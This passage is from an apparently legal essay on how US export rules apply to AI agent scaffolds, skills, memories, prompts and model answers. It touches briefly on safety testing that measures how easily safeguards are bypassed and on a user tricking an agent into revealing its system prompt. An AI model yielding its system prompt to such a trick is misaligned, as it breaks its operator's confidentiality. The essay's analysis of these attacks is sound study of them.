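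The old leak-test skill, by contrast, remains EAR99 even if the agent now uses it on the new valves. Testing is a stage of production, so the skill is production technology for a listed item. But it isn't required technology, because the company tests its ordinary valves in the same way and nothing in the skill is peculiarly responsible for the characteristics in 2A226.

This is also why a company shouldn't give all 200 skills one classification. One controlled file doesn't make the others controlled, but anyone who sends the whole library also sends that file. The company would need to remove it first, or get a licence if one is needed for that destination.

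BIS defines a "library" as a collection of technical information that may improve the performance of systems or equipment when someone consults it. A skill library fits that description fairly well. However, the definition belongs to Category 1, which covers materials, chemicals, microorganisms and toxins, and it matters only where an entry there uses the term, so it doesn't create a control on libraries in general.

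### Whether a scaffold was technology for using the weights

While 4E091 was in force, a scaffold's documentation was more likely than its code to count as technology for using the controlled weights, because the code is software. Notes on how to load the weights and connect them to tools are information for operating an item. The weights would still have been an item even though BIS listed them as technology instead of software, because the definition of "item" includes technology.

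The notes could therefore have been technology, but the list did not control them. The General Technology Note controls required technology only "according to the provisions in each Category", so an entry has to cover it. Many technology entries, such as 4E980, do this by referring to another entry. Entry 4E091 listed the parameters themselves, and BIS did not add a companion entry for software or know-how used with them.

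Even an entry controlling technology for the "use" of weights would probably not have covered most scaffolds. A scaffold and its documentation mostly concern operation, whereas BIS requires technology to cover all six activities in its definition of "use". It is unclear what overhauling or refurbishing a file of numbers would involve. BIS could have avoided this problem by naming only operation in the entry.

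The word "required" would have been a further obstacle to controlling a scaffold, because the main controlled characteristic in 4E091 was the amount of computation used in training, and a scaffold adds nothing to that when it runs a finished model. A company's private method for keeping a very large training run stable, however, might be peculiarly responsible for getting a model past 10²⁶ operations. It would then have been required for developing or producing the weights, and an entry for development technology could have covered it, but BIS did not write one. A skill that taught an agent to manage such a training run would likewise have been uncontrolled by 4E091, though much closer to the entry's purpose than an ordinary scaffold.

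Because BIS has removed 4E091, even an entry of that kind would need a new description of the weights to refer to. The June 2026 letter suggests another route, because the government restricted two models without first listing them. If BIS tried the same with a scaffold, the first step would be easier than it was with the models, since a scaffold is plainly software and BIS would not need to show that the scaffold was necessary for some other item.

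## Software controlled for what it does

No entry on the Commerce Control List names scaffolds or agents, so a scaffold's classification depends on whether its code performs a function that an entry describes. BIS has such entries for encryption and for tools that direct hacking software. For three years it also had one for a type of AI image analysis.

### Encryption

Until 1996 the State Department regulated much encryption software as a munition. On 15 November that year President Bill Clinton ordered its transfer to the Commerce Control List, except for products designed for military use. A memorandum from the White House (1996) explained that encryption had become widespread in civilian life and that its market mattered to the US economy. *Encryption (Section 742.15)*, from the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS), dates the interim rule that carried out the transfer to 30 December.

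After the transfer, source code might have counted as technology, because a programmer can read it to learn how a method works. *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996), the executive order behind the transfer, ruled this out on the grounds that the government had to control encryption software for its "functional capacity" and not for any "informational value". Under the memorandum, exporters had to treat encryption source code as a product because anyone can "easily and mechanically" turn it into object code.

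Likewise, the Python code in a scaffold that encrypts data falls under the encryption entry, 5D002, because of what it does when it runs, even if a reader could also learn something from it. This reasoning gives less support for calling a SKILL.md file software, because a model doesn't convert English into commands mechanically. Clinton's order also covered only encryption, and the current regulation, BIS's *§ 742.15 Encryption items*, still treats encryption software differently from other software because of what it does.

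Clinton found that encryption exports could do harm even if similar products were available abroad, and he set aside the statutory provisions that would have made foreign availability a reason to relax the controls. In 2025, BIS did the opposite with model weights by letting the threshold rise as open models improved.

Today an exporter needs a licence to send 5D002 software anywhere except Canada, but License Exception ENC covers most encryption products. Mass-market products have a separate entry, 5D992, with lighter rules. Publicly available source code is outside the EAR, even if its author charges royalties on commercial products that use it. This is a large change from 1996, when Clinton directed that posting encryption code on an internet site open to foreigners would count as an export unless the person posting it took precautions. Programmers challenged the encryption controls in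 court as restrictions on speech.

Some developers who publish encryption code still have to email BIS and the National Security Agency to say where it is. The Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography* explains that since 2021 this duty has applied only to code with "non-standard cryptography", meaning unpublished methods that no recognised standards body has approved. Open-source code rarely qualifies, because publishing the code usually publishes the method too. BIS's guidance page *Encryption items not subject to the EAR* still mentions the email as if every developer had to send it, which the regulation doesn't require.

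A scaffold that reaches its model over the internet normally uses an encrypted connection, with encryption code from a public library. On the same guidance page, BIS says that a product doesn't become publicly available just because it includes or calls open-source encryption. The product is a new item, and the exporter has to evaluate it "as a whole". The Ohio valve company therefore has to check the encryption entries before it treats its private scaffold as EAR99. The scaffold may be exempt, since the law firm Akin Gump notes that some exclusions depend on a product's primary function. If it isn't exempt, the company can probably still send it to Mexico without applying for a licence, but it may first have to classify the product and report to BIS.

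### Intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 states that agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use items to control. In December 2013 it added the term "intrusion software." Under the definition BIS later adopted, the term means software that is designed or modified to avoid a device's monitoring tools or defeat its protections, and that then takes or changes data or makes a program follow outside instructions.

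The group controlled the technology for developing intrusion software, and the equipment and software used to create, operate, deliver or communicate with it, but not intrusion software itself. An exploit (a program that takes advantage of a security flaw) is therefore usually EAR99, while a tool built to deliver exploits may be on the list.

BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) proposed to adopt these controls in the United States. It would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada, with almost no licence exceptions. Applications for products with certain capabilities, including the use of flaws unknown to the vendor, would have faced a presumption of denial. BIS stated that the controls would cover some products for penetration testing, in which a company pays specialists to attack its network and find weaknesses. They would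 also have covered proprietary research on vulnerabilities.

Security researchers objected strongly, and BIS received almost 300 comments. Many argued that the entries described the wrong things and would require licences for much legitimate work. Bratus (2015), a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, called the language overbroad and vague, and wrote that BIS's attempts to clarify it had fixed neither problem. The control on technology worried people most. A researcher who finds a flaw often has to show the vendor how someone could exploit it, and if the vendor is abroad, that explanation could have counted as an export of technology for developing intrusion software.

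The United States went back to the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2016 and 2017 instead of having BIS revise its proposal. It negotiated three changes, which the group published in December 2017. The first changed the wording from "operation" of, or "communication with", intrusion software to "command and control" of it. The second excluded technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an incident. The third excluded software that only provides basic updates with the permission of the system's owner or administrator.

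BIS adopted the revised text in the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021), which took effect on 7 March 2022 after a delay. Entry 4D004 now covers software "specially designed" or modified to create, deliver or exercise "command and control" over intrusion software. Entry 4E001 covers the related technology.

### "Command and control" and "specially designed"

BIS did not define "command and control" when it adopted the new text. Security specialists use the term for directing software already on other machines by sending it instructions and receiving its results. This is narrower than "communication with", which might have covered any program that exchanged data with intrusion software, including a defender's analysis tool. Many scaffolds direct dozens of helper agents, which is a form of command and control in the ordinary sense, but 4D004 applies only if the software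 being directed is intrusion software.

BIS's *Definitions of Terms* defines "specially designed" in two steps. An item meets the first step if its development gave it properties that are "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or functions in the control entry. BIS also uses that phrase to define "required" technology. Software for use with certain listed equipment can meet the first step too. The second step releases some software, such as software developed for general use, with no particular type of product in mind, if documents from the time of development show this.

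The first step is to determine what the software can do as a result of its development. A company can't avoid the entry by calling its product defensive. BIS acknowledges in its *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) that much penetration testing software is specially designed to command and deliver intrusion software. The word "modified" in 4D004 also means a general-purpose tool can come under the entry later, when someone adapts it.

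### License Exception ACE

Because the entry covers so many legitimate tools, BIS created License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE) alongside it. BIS estimated that exporters of items under the new entries would use ACE for about 1,010 shipments a year and need a licence for only about 50. It estimated that the extra licence applications under the whole rule would cost $2,520 a year, or 84 hours of paperwork at $30 an hour. One commenter called this a gross underestimate. That seems fair, because the figure excludes the work of deciding whether a product is on the list.

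ACE is unavailable for countries under the strictest controls, such as Iran. It is also generally unavailable for government users in a wider group of countries that includes China and Russia, and for people acting on those governments' behalf. Private users in China and Russia can receive items under ACE only in certain cases. Banks, insurers, civilian medical institutions and subsidiaries of US companies qualify, and so do recipients involved in vulnerability disclosure or incident response. An exporter can't use ACE for any recipient that it knows, or has reason to know, will use the item on information systems without their owners' permission.

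Vulnerability disclosure and incident response have fairly narrow definitions. The recipient must be responsible for fixing the flaw or handling the incident, or for coordinating that work, and the exchange must serve that purpose. Some commenters wanted BIS to include routine sharing among researchers, but BIS declined in its final rule in the Federal Register (2022). It replied that much of this sharing, such as describing attackers' methods or naming products with flaws, was already not controlled.

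The rules also treat technology and software differently. Technology exchanged for disclosure or incident response is outside 4E001 whoever receives it, including a foreign government. A 4D004 tool sent for the same purpose is still on the list and depends on ACE, so a Chinese government agency can't receive it without a licence. If a skill contains both an explanation of a flaw and a program that 4D004 describes, its author may be free to send that agency the explanation but not the program.

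A testing tool with usable encryption of the kind described in 5D002 is classified under 5D002 instead of 4D004, and License Exception ENC applies instead of ACE. Exporters could have avoided ACE's limit on unauthorised use by adding encryption to a tool, so BIS put an equivalent limit into ENC in the 2022 rule.

### Geospatial image analysis

On 6 January 2020 BIS used its temporary series for new items to control a specific kind of AI software, under ECCN 0D521. BIS's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) covered software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of model often used on images, to analyse geospatial imagery such as satellite pictures. To fall under the entry, the software had to do all of the following:

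1. Give the user a graphical interface for picking out objects, such as vehicles or houses, as training samples.
2. Adjust the scale, colour and rotation of the samples that show the object.
3. Train the network to detect the object.
4. Use the trained network to find the object in images by matching its rotational pattern.

Exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada, and the only exception was for certain exports to or for the US government.

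A list of features like this makes it fairly clear to companies whether the entry covers their software. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advised that the entry probably didn't cover software that lacked one of the four features, but probably did cover separate programs that met all four when working together. If BIS wrote a similar entry for agent code, a company probably couldn't avoid it by dividing the listed functions between a scaffold and the scripts in two skills, though the entry would apply only if the pieces performed those functions together.

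Such a list also goes out of date quickly. An agent that chose its own training samples would not need a graphical interface, and many newer image models are not convolutional networks. Either difference would have taken a product outside 0D521, even if it found vehicles in satellite pictures just as well.

The control is no longer in force. An entry in the temporary series lasts one year, and BIS can extend it twice if the government has proposed the same control to its international partners. The United States proposed the control to the Wassenaar Arrangement, but because of the pandemic the group did not formally meet in 2020 and had little time to consider the proposal in 2021. In its *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), BIS extended the entry a second time, to 6 January 2023. A further extension would have required a determination by the Under Secretary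 in charge of BIS and a notice in the Federal Register.

The control on 0D521 software lapsed on 6 January 2023. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, the table of temporary entries, gives that date as when the software becomes EAR99 unless BIS renews or reclassifies it, and the table's history shows no amendment after January 2022. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2020) had said the control would lapse if the Wassenaar Arrangement didn't adopt it. The table still contained the entry in June 2026, so the control is easy to mistake for a current one. Cremean, writing in 2025, cites an article about the entry to support a description of existing controls on AI software.

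### Two scaffolds that run the same model

A hypothetical US company sells two private scaffolds, both written in Python and connected to the same closed model. The first is for general programming and lets the model read and edit files, run commands and test the results. The second is for testing the security of clients' networks with their permission. One component delivers test programs to the client's machines and directs them during the exercise, and those programs meet the definition of intrusion software. This example leaves encryption aside for now.

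The security scaffold falls under 4D004 because its component for delivery and for command and control is peculiarly responsible for the functions in the entry. The release for general-purpose software doesn't apply, because the company built the component for this one use. The clients' consent doesn't change the classification and matters only later, when the company checks whether it can use ACE.

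The general scaffold does not fall under 4D004, even though the model might use it to write an exploit. Its file editor and command line work equally well for any kind of program, so nothing in it is peculiarly responsible for generating intrusion software. If someone argued that the command line was enough to bring the scaffold under 4D004, the company could rely on the release for general-purpose software, provided it had kept its design documents. Without such a limit, 4D004 would cover ordinary text editors and compilers, since people also use those to write exploits.

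Neither classification depends on the model's ability. A more capable model might make the general scaffold better at finding and exploiting flaws than the security scaffold was a year earlier, but the classifications would stay the same. The entry works well when a dangerous ability comes from a specialised tool, but badly when it comes from the model and the surrounding code is ordinary.

Not every security scaffold falls under 4D004. One that only reads a client's source code, looks for flaws and writes a report would probably have the same classification as the general scaffold, because it doesn't create, direct or deliver intrusion software.

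For the scaffold that does fall under 4D004, the need for a licence depends on the recipient. The table assumes that the company has no reason to expect unauthorised use and that no other restriction applies:

| Recipient of the security scaffold | Can the company use ACE? |
|---|---|
| Private company in Germany | Yes |
| Private insurer in China | Yes |
| Chinese software company, to fix a flaw in its own product | Yes |
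| Chinese software company, to improve its security in general | No |
| Chinese government agency | No |
| Company in Iran | No |

If the general scaffold is EAR99, it could normally be exported without a licence to all of these recipients except the Iranian company, unless the rules on users and uses required a licence.

Encryption could change both classifications. If the security scaffold encrypts the instructions it sends to the test programs, it probably moves to 5D002, and the company has to look at ENC instead of ACE. According to BIS's FAQs, parts of the source code without encryption functions may still fall under Category 4 if the company exports them separately. The general scaffold might also come under an encryption entry because of its connection to the model, but that wouldn't make it a cybersecurity item.

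A change as small as adding the delivery component can also bring the general scaffold under 4D004, because the new version is software "modified" for a listed function. If an engineer puts the component in a skill's script instead, the script falls under 4D004, but the scaffold can stay outside it when the company sends the scaffold alone. If the company sells the two as one product, BIS could treat them as a single item, by the same logic as its guidance on products that call encryption code. The company therefore has to check the classification of each release, including the skills it supplies with the scaffold.

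The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) suggests in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that some of the model's answers could arguably count as technology, because they may contain information necessary for developing or using listed cyber tools. If he is right, an answer with that content could be controlled even when it came through the general scaffold.

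## Controlled know-how written into prompts, skills and outputs

Export rules on technology apply to information regardless of which file contains it or whether a person or a model wrote it. An engineer's drawing, a system prompt and a model's answer can all contain the same controlled know-how. A paragraph in an agent's skill folder may therefore need a licence even if the agent's code does not.

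### Technical data under the ITAR

The State Department's counterpart to "technology" is "technical data". The definition in *Technical data*, from the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), covers information "required" for activities such as designing, making, operating, testing, repairing or modifying defense articles, which are broadly the items on the Munitions List. This information can take the form of "instructions", a description that easily fits a SKILL.md file. Technical data also includes certain classified information, information under an invention secrecy order (which bars an inventor from disclosing an invention), and software directly related to defense articles.

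Whether a file of English instructions is a program matters less under the ITAR, because software can also be technical data. Information has to be "required" and software has to be "directly related", but both can need approval. The ITAR also joins its list of activities with "or", so instructions for operating a weapon can be technical data on their own. An EAR entry for "use" technology covers only information that spans all six activities, unless the entry names them separately.

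The ITAR definition of technical data excludes public domain information, basic marketing information, general descriptions of systems, and scientific or engineering principles that schools and universities commonly teach. It doesn't contain the EAR's "peculiarly responsible" test. An agent prompt that describes what a military radar is for would normally be outside the ITAR, but a prompt with the steps for testing that radar might not be.

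A supplier can't always tell from the finished product which department controls the know-how. In a note on the word "required", the Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of a component that is on the Commerce Control List but goes into an aircraft on the Munitions List. Unclassified know-how required to make the component comes under the EAR unless the Munitions List specifically names that know-how. Technical data for making a component under the ITAR stays under the ITAR even if the equipment used to make it is subject to the EAR. A skill for running an ordinary commercial milling machine could therefore contain ITAR technical data if it records how to make such a component.

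The Energy Department has a separate rule, known as Part 810, on sharing nuclear technology with foreign programmes.

### Whether a model's answer can be an export

In 2025 the Law Reform Institute, a legal policy group, argued in Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* that both regimes already apply to what AI models produce. Its main reason is that neither regime's definition of controlled information depends on who wrote it. A missile guidance schematic is equally dangerous in a leaked document and in a chatbot's reply.

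The institute also tested models from four leading US developers with an expert who had analysed ITAR classifications for the State Department. Every model produced information that would probably count as technical data in at least one category of weapon. The testers asked plain questions and did not try to get round the models' safeguards. They described the result as a proof of concept and have not published the categories, so outsiders can't check the classifications.

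If such an answer reaches a user in China, it counts as an export, and the user is the recipient. The EAR defines the exporter as the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control" the sending of an item. The institute concludes that, for a closed model, this is the company that developed the model and gave the user access. The company can screen users and block answers, even if imperfectly. Civil liability for export violations doesn't depend on intent, so a company might be liable even if the user tricked the model.

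That reading is plausible, but it stretches a definition that BIS wrote for people who decide to send a particular thing. An AI company decides to offer a service but doesn't choose the answers. The question is much easier for a skill library, because a company that sends one abroad has chosen both the files and the recipient.

The institute does not think AI companies can comply fully at present. Classifying one piece of technical information can take an expert hours, and the result depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can lie about. Blocking every subject on the control lists would make the models much less useful for ordinary research and engineering. The institute therefore asks BIS and the State Department for guidance that focuses on the most sensitive fields and allows for some failures. It also wants them to consider whether foreign models can give the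 same answers. The EAR already has provisions on foreign availability, but they apply item by item.

### Testing the argument against "required"

An answer can be technology, as the institute says, but it is controlled under the EAR only if a list entry also covers it. Most technical answers from a chatbot would fail the "required" test. An explanation of how radar measures distance, for example, is as useful for building an unlisted radar as a listed one. In BIS's 400 MHz example, a model that explained only technologies A, B and C would have released nothing that the entry controls. The institute's tests don't show how often models explain the equivalent of D and E, because it compared the answers only with the ITAR.

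Whether an answer is controlled also depends on its accuracy, because a made-up setting that doesn't work can hardly be peculiarly responsible for reaching a controlled level of performance. The institute did not build anything to check the answers, so some that looked controlled may have been plausible mistakes. An AI company has the same problem on a much larger scale, since it can't be sure an answer is controlled without knowing whether it is correct.

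Models learn mostly from public text, and published information is outside the EAR. The institute argues, however, that a model can combine scattered facts or reason beyond them to produce information that no source contained. It adds that an answer to one user isn't a publication.

In the 400 MHz example, if D and E are both in published papers and the model merely summarises them, the answer is probably outside the EAR. If nobody has published E and the model works it out correctly, the institute's argument is strong, because E is new and required. The case is harder if D and E are both public but nobody has written that they work together. If any competent engineer would combine them, the answer adds very little to what is public. If the hard part was picking those two from hundreds of candidates, the choice may be the required know-how. BIS's definition of "required" has no rule for new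 combinations of published facts.

### Questions and answers in safety tests

AI companies deliberately produce sensitive information when they test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Bloomfield and colleagues examined how export controls affect this work. Two of the three authors work at the Law Reform Institute, so their analysis is not independent support for the institute's view of outputs.

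Evaluators test a model with short knowledge questions, multi-step tasks and long conversations, and record how easily someone can get past its safeguards. The EAR controls some unpublished information on producing listed pathogens and toxins, and the ITAR covers biological agents designed or modified for military purposes. The prompts, test protocols, model responses and final report may therefore all contain controlled information.

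Prompts, experts' reference answers and model responses are unlikely to contain equal amounts of controlled know-how. A short question usually reveals little, unless it describes most of a procedure and asks for the missing step. An expert's reference answer is much more likely to be controlled, because the expert wrote it to be correct and complete. Whether the model's response is controlled depends partly on how accurate it is. A response that is wrong throughout probably contains nothing "required", but a correct one may. A foreign expert who grades the response will have read it before anyone knows whether it is correct.

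Many of the best biosecurity experts are foreign nationals, and showing them controlled information in the United States is a deemed export. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that one round of testing could require several authorisations from two agencies with different criteria. Repairing the model's safeguards afterwards could require further authorisations. Companies want to finish testing within weeks, so they may have to delay a release, leave out foreign experts or risk breaking the law. The same problem affects outside partners, such as specialist testing firms and the British government's AI institute.

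The burden under the EAR depends heavily on nationality. Certain biological technologies need no licence for countries in the Australia Group, whose 43 members cooperate against chemical and biological weapons. Canada and the United Kingdom are both members, so some of the exchanges that worry Bloomfield and colleagues would count as exports but need no licence. Experts from outside the group are harder to include. One licence exception covers foreign government bodies working with the United States or an ally on biodefence, and BIS can issue a licence for repeated transfers over several years. The State Department can also issue such licences, but the ITAR's exemptions for Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom do not cover controlled information on biological agents.

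Bloomfield and colleagues ask both agencies to confirm that genuine safety tests serve national security, explain which licences suit them and guarantee response times. They also propose an EAR exception and a matching ITAR exemption for approved organisations. Both could be limited to experts from low-risk countries, and the organisations would have to screen staff, keep records and accept audits. Bloomfield and colleagues want similar treatment for chemical, radiological and nuclear tests. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), had already asked for general authorisations covering all these fields in the company's submission to the White House science office.

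None of this would end the controls on the information itself. Bloomfield and colleagues see some value in those controls, because a developer that could be liable when its public model gives controlled information to foreigners has a good reason to test the model before release.

### Skills that record a proprietary process

Biosecurity evaluators at least know that they are handling sensitive material. Engineers who let an agent build up a skill library may not.

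Suppose a Kansas company makes hinges for civil aircraft and for a military aircraft covered by entry 9A610. The military hinge is specially designed for that aircraft, so it falls under 9A610 too, and entry 9E610 covers the technology required to make it. The company's engineers have found, but never published, an order of finishing steps that lets the military hinge meet a requirement the civil hinge doesn't have.

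An agent helps to plan each job. After 60 jobs, the company asks it to write a skill from its session records. Most of the two-page skill explains how to open a job file, write the report and follow workshop practices that the company uses on both hinges. One paragraph gives the order of the finishing steps and explains how to tell when to stop. That paragraph is peculiar to making the military hinge, so it is probably required technology under 9E610. The company would need a licence or an exception to send it to most countries, even though no engineer wrote it.

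Condensing session records into a skill tends to concentrate controlled know-how. The records contain hundreds of pages of routine work, and a good skill leaves out whatever a capable model already knows. It keeps the know-how that made the work succeed, which is close to what BIS means by "peculiarly responsible". Removing the aircraft's name wouldn't help, because the skill would still contain the steps that make the military hinge work.

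The agent could also copy the controlled paragraph into the civil skill, for example after finding that the same steps make civil hinges last longer. The steps would still be controlled there under the Bureau of Industry and Security's General Technology Note. The company may have been lawfully sending the civil skill to a Mexican supplier without a licence, and the next automatic update would include the controlled paragraph. The company could argue that steps useful for both hinges were never peculiar to the military one, but this would be much more convincing if it had used them on both from the start.

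*Technology Definitions*, from the Pentagon's technology security agency (DTSA), reproduces a note to the EAR's definition of "technology" under which modifying an existing design creates a new item. If the agent adapts a civil hinge for the military aircraft, its notes on the changes are technology for developing or producing the new hinge, so the company can't rely on the old hinge's classification.

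Moving the finishing steps into a Python script does not avoid export controls either if a reader can still find them in the comments or a table of settings. JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* applies the same principle to training data under ITAR. A dataset that reflects the performance specifications of a listed weapon may be technical data whatever its file type.

Much valuable know-how falls outside these rules because it has nothing to do with a listed item. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, objects to US firms selling Chinese AI developers specialised training data, including reasoning written out by experts, and says there is currently "no rule at all". This is a slight overstatement, since a dataset containing the Kansas company's finishing steps would already be controlled. But a thousand expert examples of how to write web software would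 probably not be required for anything on the list, however much they improved a Chinese model. Dagher wants the Justice Department to restrict such sales under its existing data security programme. Skills have the same gap. A skill library that makes an agent much better at general programming will usually be easier to export than a single paragraph of controlled know-how about a hinge.

### Memories that nobody reviews

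Someone can review a skill before the company shares it, but an agent's memory may grow by a line or two after every session, with no obvious time for a review. The Kansas agent might note in March that a hinge warped at the second step, in April that a slower pass prevented this, and in June which gauge shows the problem earliest. No single note describes the process, but an engineer who read all three could learn much of it.

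BIS's definition of "required" refers to a "portion" of technology and doesn't say the portion has to be in one file, so a company should consider what someone could learn from the whole memory. It also can't rely on the argument that may protect an answer assembled from public papers, because nobody has published the notes in the memory.

Ordinary document controls don't work well on the notes an agent writes to its memory. A company can mark a drawing as controlled when it issues it, and the mark stays on every copy. An agent that paraphrases the drawing in its memory may leave out the mark, and a later search for the drawing's number won't find the note. Deleting the drawing doesn't delete the note. If the civil and military teams share one memory, the agent may use the note to answer a foreign engineer's question about a civil hinge.

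The Law Reform Institute recommends in Just Security that AI companies manage their internal models with technology control plans, which universities and defence contractors already use. These plans combine logs, staff screening, limits on access, training and regular audits. An engineering company could adapt one by giving each controlled project its own memory. It could also give every new note the classification of the most restricted file the agent opened in that session, until an engineer reviews the note. This would temporarily restrict many harmless notes, such as a customer's preferred language for reports, and someone would have to spend time releasing them.

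## Published material and the First Amendment

The Kansas company could take its finishing steps outside the EAR by posting them on a public website, though it probably never would, because competitors would read them too and its military contracts may forbid it. The EAR stops restricting a method once it is public, even though it restricts sharing the same method privately with one foreign supplier. This is partly because no licence can recall what anyone can download, and partly because of the Constitution. The Harvard Law Review essay on the June 2026 order describes the exclusion for published material as writing First Amendment values into the regulations. The First Amendment bars the government from abridging freedom of speech, and programmers have used it to challenge export controls since the 1990s.

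### What counts as published

*§ 734.7 Published*, in the eCFR, treats unclassified technology or software as published when it is "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Examples include subscriptions open to anyone, public libraries, open conferences and public websites. The exclusion also covers a manuscript, dataset or algorithm that an author sends to a journal's reviewers, provided the author intends it to become public if the journal accepts it.

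Published items are subject to fewer BIS rules than EAR99 items, because most of the restrictions on users and uses don't apply to them. Treasury's sanctions and the ban on helping someone build weapons of mass destruction still apply.

BIS doesn't generally require people to get permission before publishing. In older guidance, it told researchers that the exclusion covers technology that becomes public through the transaction itself, so a scientist could send a paper on a controlled subject to a foreign journal without a licence. The State Department has been stricter under the ITAR, taking the position that a person needs approval before putting technical data in the public domain.

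### The exceptions for encryption and firearms

Published encryption software classified under 5D002 stays subject to the EAR unless its source code is public and meets the conditions in the encryption rules. A compiled encryption tool posted in a public skill folder without its source code can therefore still be subject to the EAR.

BIS added a second exception, section 734.7(c), in January 2020, when the State Department transferred control of most civilian firearms to the Commerce Department. It covers software and technology for making a firearm, or a firearm's frame or receiver (its main structural part), that someone posts online in a form ready to go into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. BIS's two examples are AMF, a format that describes a shape to a printer, and G-code, a list of commands that move a machine tool. In the Federal Register rule that made the change,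 BIS said it would require authorisation to send the transferred firearms to any country, and to release the related technology and software to foreign persons in the United States.

This exception is the closest the EAR comes to a rule about published instructions that a machine carries out, and it is narrow. A book on gunsmithing is still published material, and so is a SKILL.md file that explains in English how to design a receiver, even if a G-code file in the same folder is controlled. An agent may be able to turn that English into G-code without help, so the difference between the two files matters less in practice. An argument that such a skill is also "ready" for the machine would stretch the text, because the printer receives the file that the agent produces.

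### Fundamental research

A neighbouring section, *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2023), excludes this material from export controls even before publication, if the researchers intend to publish it. BIS defines fundamental research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily share widely, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The exclusion still applies if a sponsor reviews a paper in advance to protect a patent or remove its own confidential information, but not if the sponsor can block publication for other reasons.

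Suppose a university laboratory builds an agent that plans chemistry experiments and intends to publish the agent's skills and scaffold with a paper. Foreign students can work on both from the start without raising a deemed export problem. The agent's session logs are less clearly covered, because the exclusion requires an intention to publish and the laboratory may not plan to publish them. A company's research can also qualify, but if the company decides to keep a scaffold secret, the scaffold is subject to the EAR from then on.

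The exclusion covers what researchers produce but not controlled technology that someone gives them. If the Kansas company lent its hinge skill to a university project, the finishing steps would stay controlled even if the project's results were not.

### A public repository, a marketplace, a company and a leak

A skill in a public code repository with an open-source licence is published. Anyone can read it, copy it and pass it on, so the EAR does not apply to foreign downloads. If a company later adds its own unpublished procedures to a private copy, the exclusion for published material does not cover those additions.

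The answer is less certain if the author posts the folder publicly but forbids redistribution, as the optional licence field in SKILL.md allows. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) raised a similar problem about 4E091, observing that its exclusion for published weights would depend on the terms of a model's licence. Copyright alone can hardly disqualify a skill, because BIS lists libraries as an example of publication, and readers may not reprint most library books. A confidentiality agreement is different because it stops the reader from passing on the information in any form. The better reading is that a public skill still counts as published if its licence forbids copying, but not if readers must agree to keep its contents confidential.

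An earlier version of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Published information and software* required publications to be free or to cost no more than their reproduction and distribution. Reproducing and distributing a folder of text costs almost nothing, so a skill sold in a marketplace would have had trouble qualifying as published. BIS dropped that limit in 2016. The current section accepts subscriptions open to any individual who wants to "obtain or purchase" the information, so a $40 skill can be published if anyone may buy it. University of Washington's *Publicly Available (EAR)*, a plain-language guide, describes public websites as having "no access controls". A checkout page is arguably an access control, but the regulation allows payment. A skill is probably unpublished if its seller approves each buyer or makes buyers promise not to disclose the contents.

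A skill that a company shares only with its own staff is unpublished, even if an administrator sends the folder to 50,000 employees in 30 countries, because it is not available to the public.

A leaked system prompt is the hardest of these cases. Suppose a user tricks a commercial agent into revealing its system prompt and posts the text online, where thousands of people copy it. The regulation doesn't explicitly require that the owner be the one to release the material. Its purpose also favours treating the prompt as published, because controlling a text that anyone can already get achieves nothing. But the owner has never lifted its restrictions on further dissemination, and the user who leaked the prompt has no power to lift them. If any leak counted as publication, an exporter could also arrange one to escape the rules.

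The text can be read either way. A cautious owner would keep treating its own copy as unpublished. The risk is smaller for a stranger who reads the prompt on a public forum. For most prompts the answer makes no difference, because they are EAR99 or outside the EAR. It would matter much more for a leaked skill that contained the Kansas company's finishing steps. The leaked copy of Claude Code that Barbaste and colleagues studied raises the same question for a whole scaffold.

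The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic had a "plausible out" under this section because its software was widely disseminated. That argument looks weak for a closed model, because the exclusion applies to the software or technology that someone has made available. The public could buy answers from the two models, but Anthropic never released the weights or the code.

### When source code is speech

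BIS could add a third exception for skills or weights, as it did for firearm files, but the Constitution limits how far it could go. Most of the relevant law comes from disputes over software for encryption and copying, which federal courts of appeals decided between 1999 and 2001. Each court's rulings bind only the lower courts in its region, called a circuit.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper and in source code, and later wrote English instructions that amounted to a prose version of the code. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export them. According to an essay in Lawfare, Bernstein sued and won in the district court, which held that the paper and the source code were speech and that the restriction was an unconstitutional prior restraint.

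On 6 May 1999, after the controls had moved to the Commerce Department, a Ninth Circuit panel ruled 2–1 for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. It found the licensing rules defective because officials had almost unlimited discretion, an application could wait indefinitely once it reached the president, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The judges limited their ruling to source code and did not hold that all software is expressive.

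The government had argued that code differs from prose because it directly controls a machine. The majority rejected the idea that "one drop of 'direct functionality'" could remove constitutional protection. In the passage from the early cases that best fits prompts, it predicted that computers would soon respond to spoken commands and said that this shouldn't give the government unrestricted power to license speech.

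The *Bernstein* opinion has no binding force, however, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it on 30 September 1999 so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, the rehearing never took place, and the district court dismissed the case in 2003. Lawyers can still cite the opinion's reasoning as persuasive, but accounts that present it as settled Ninth Circuit law are wrong.

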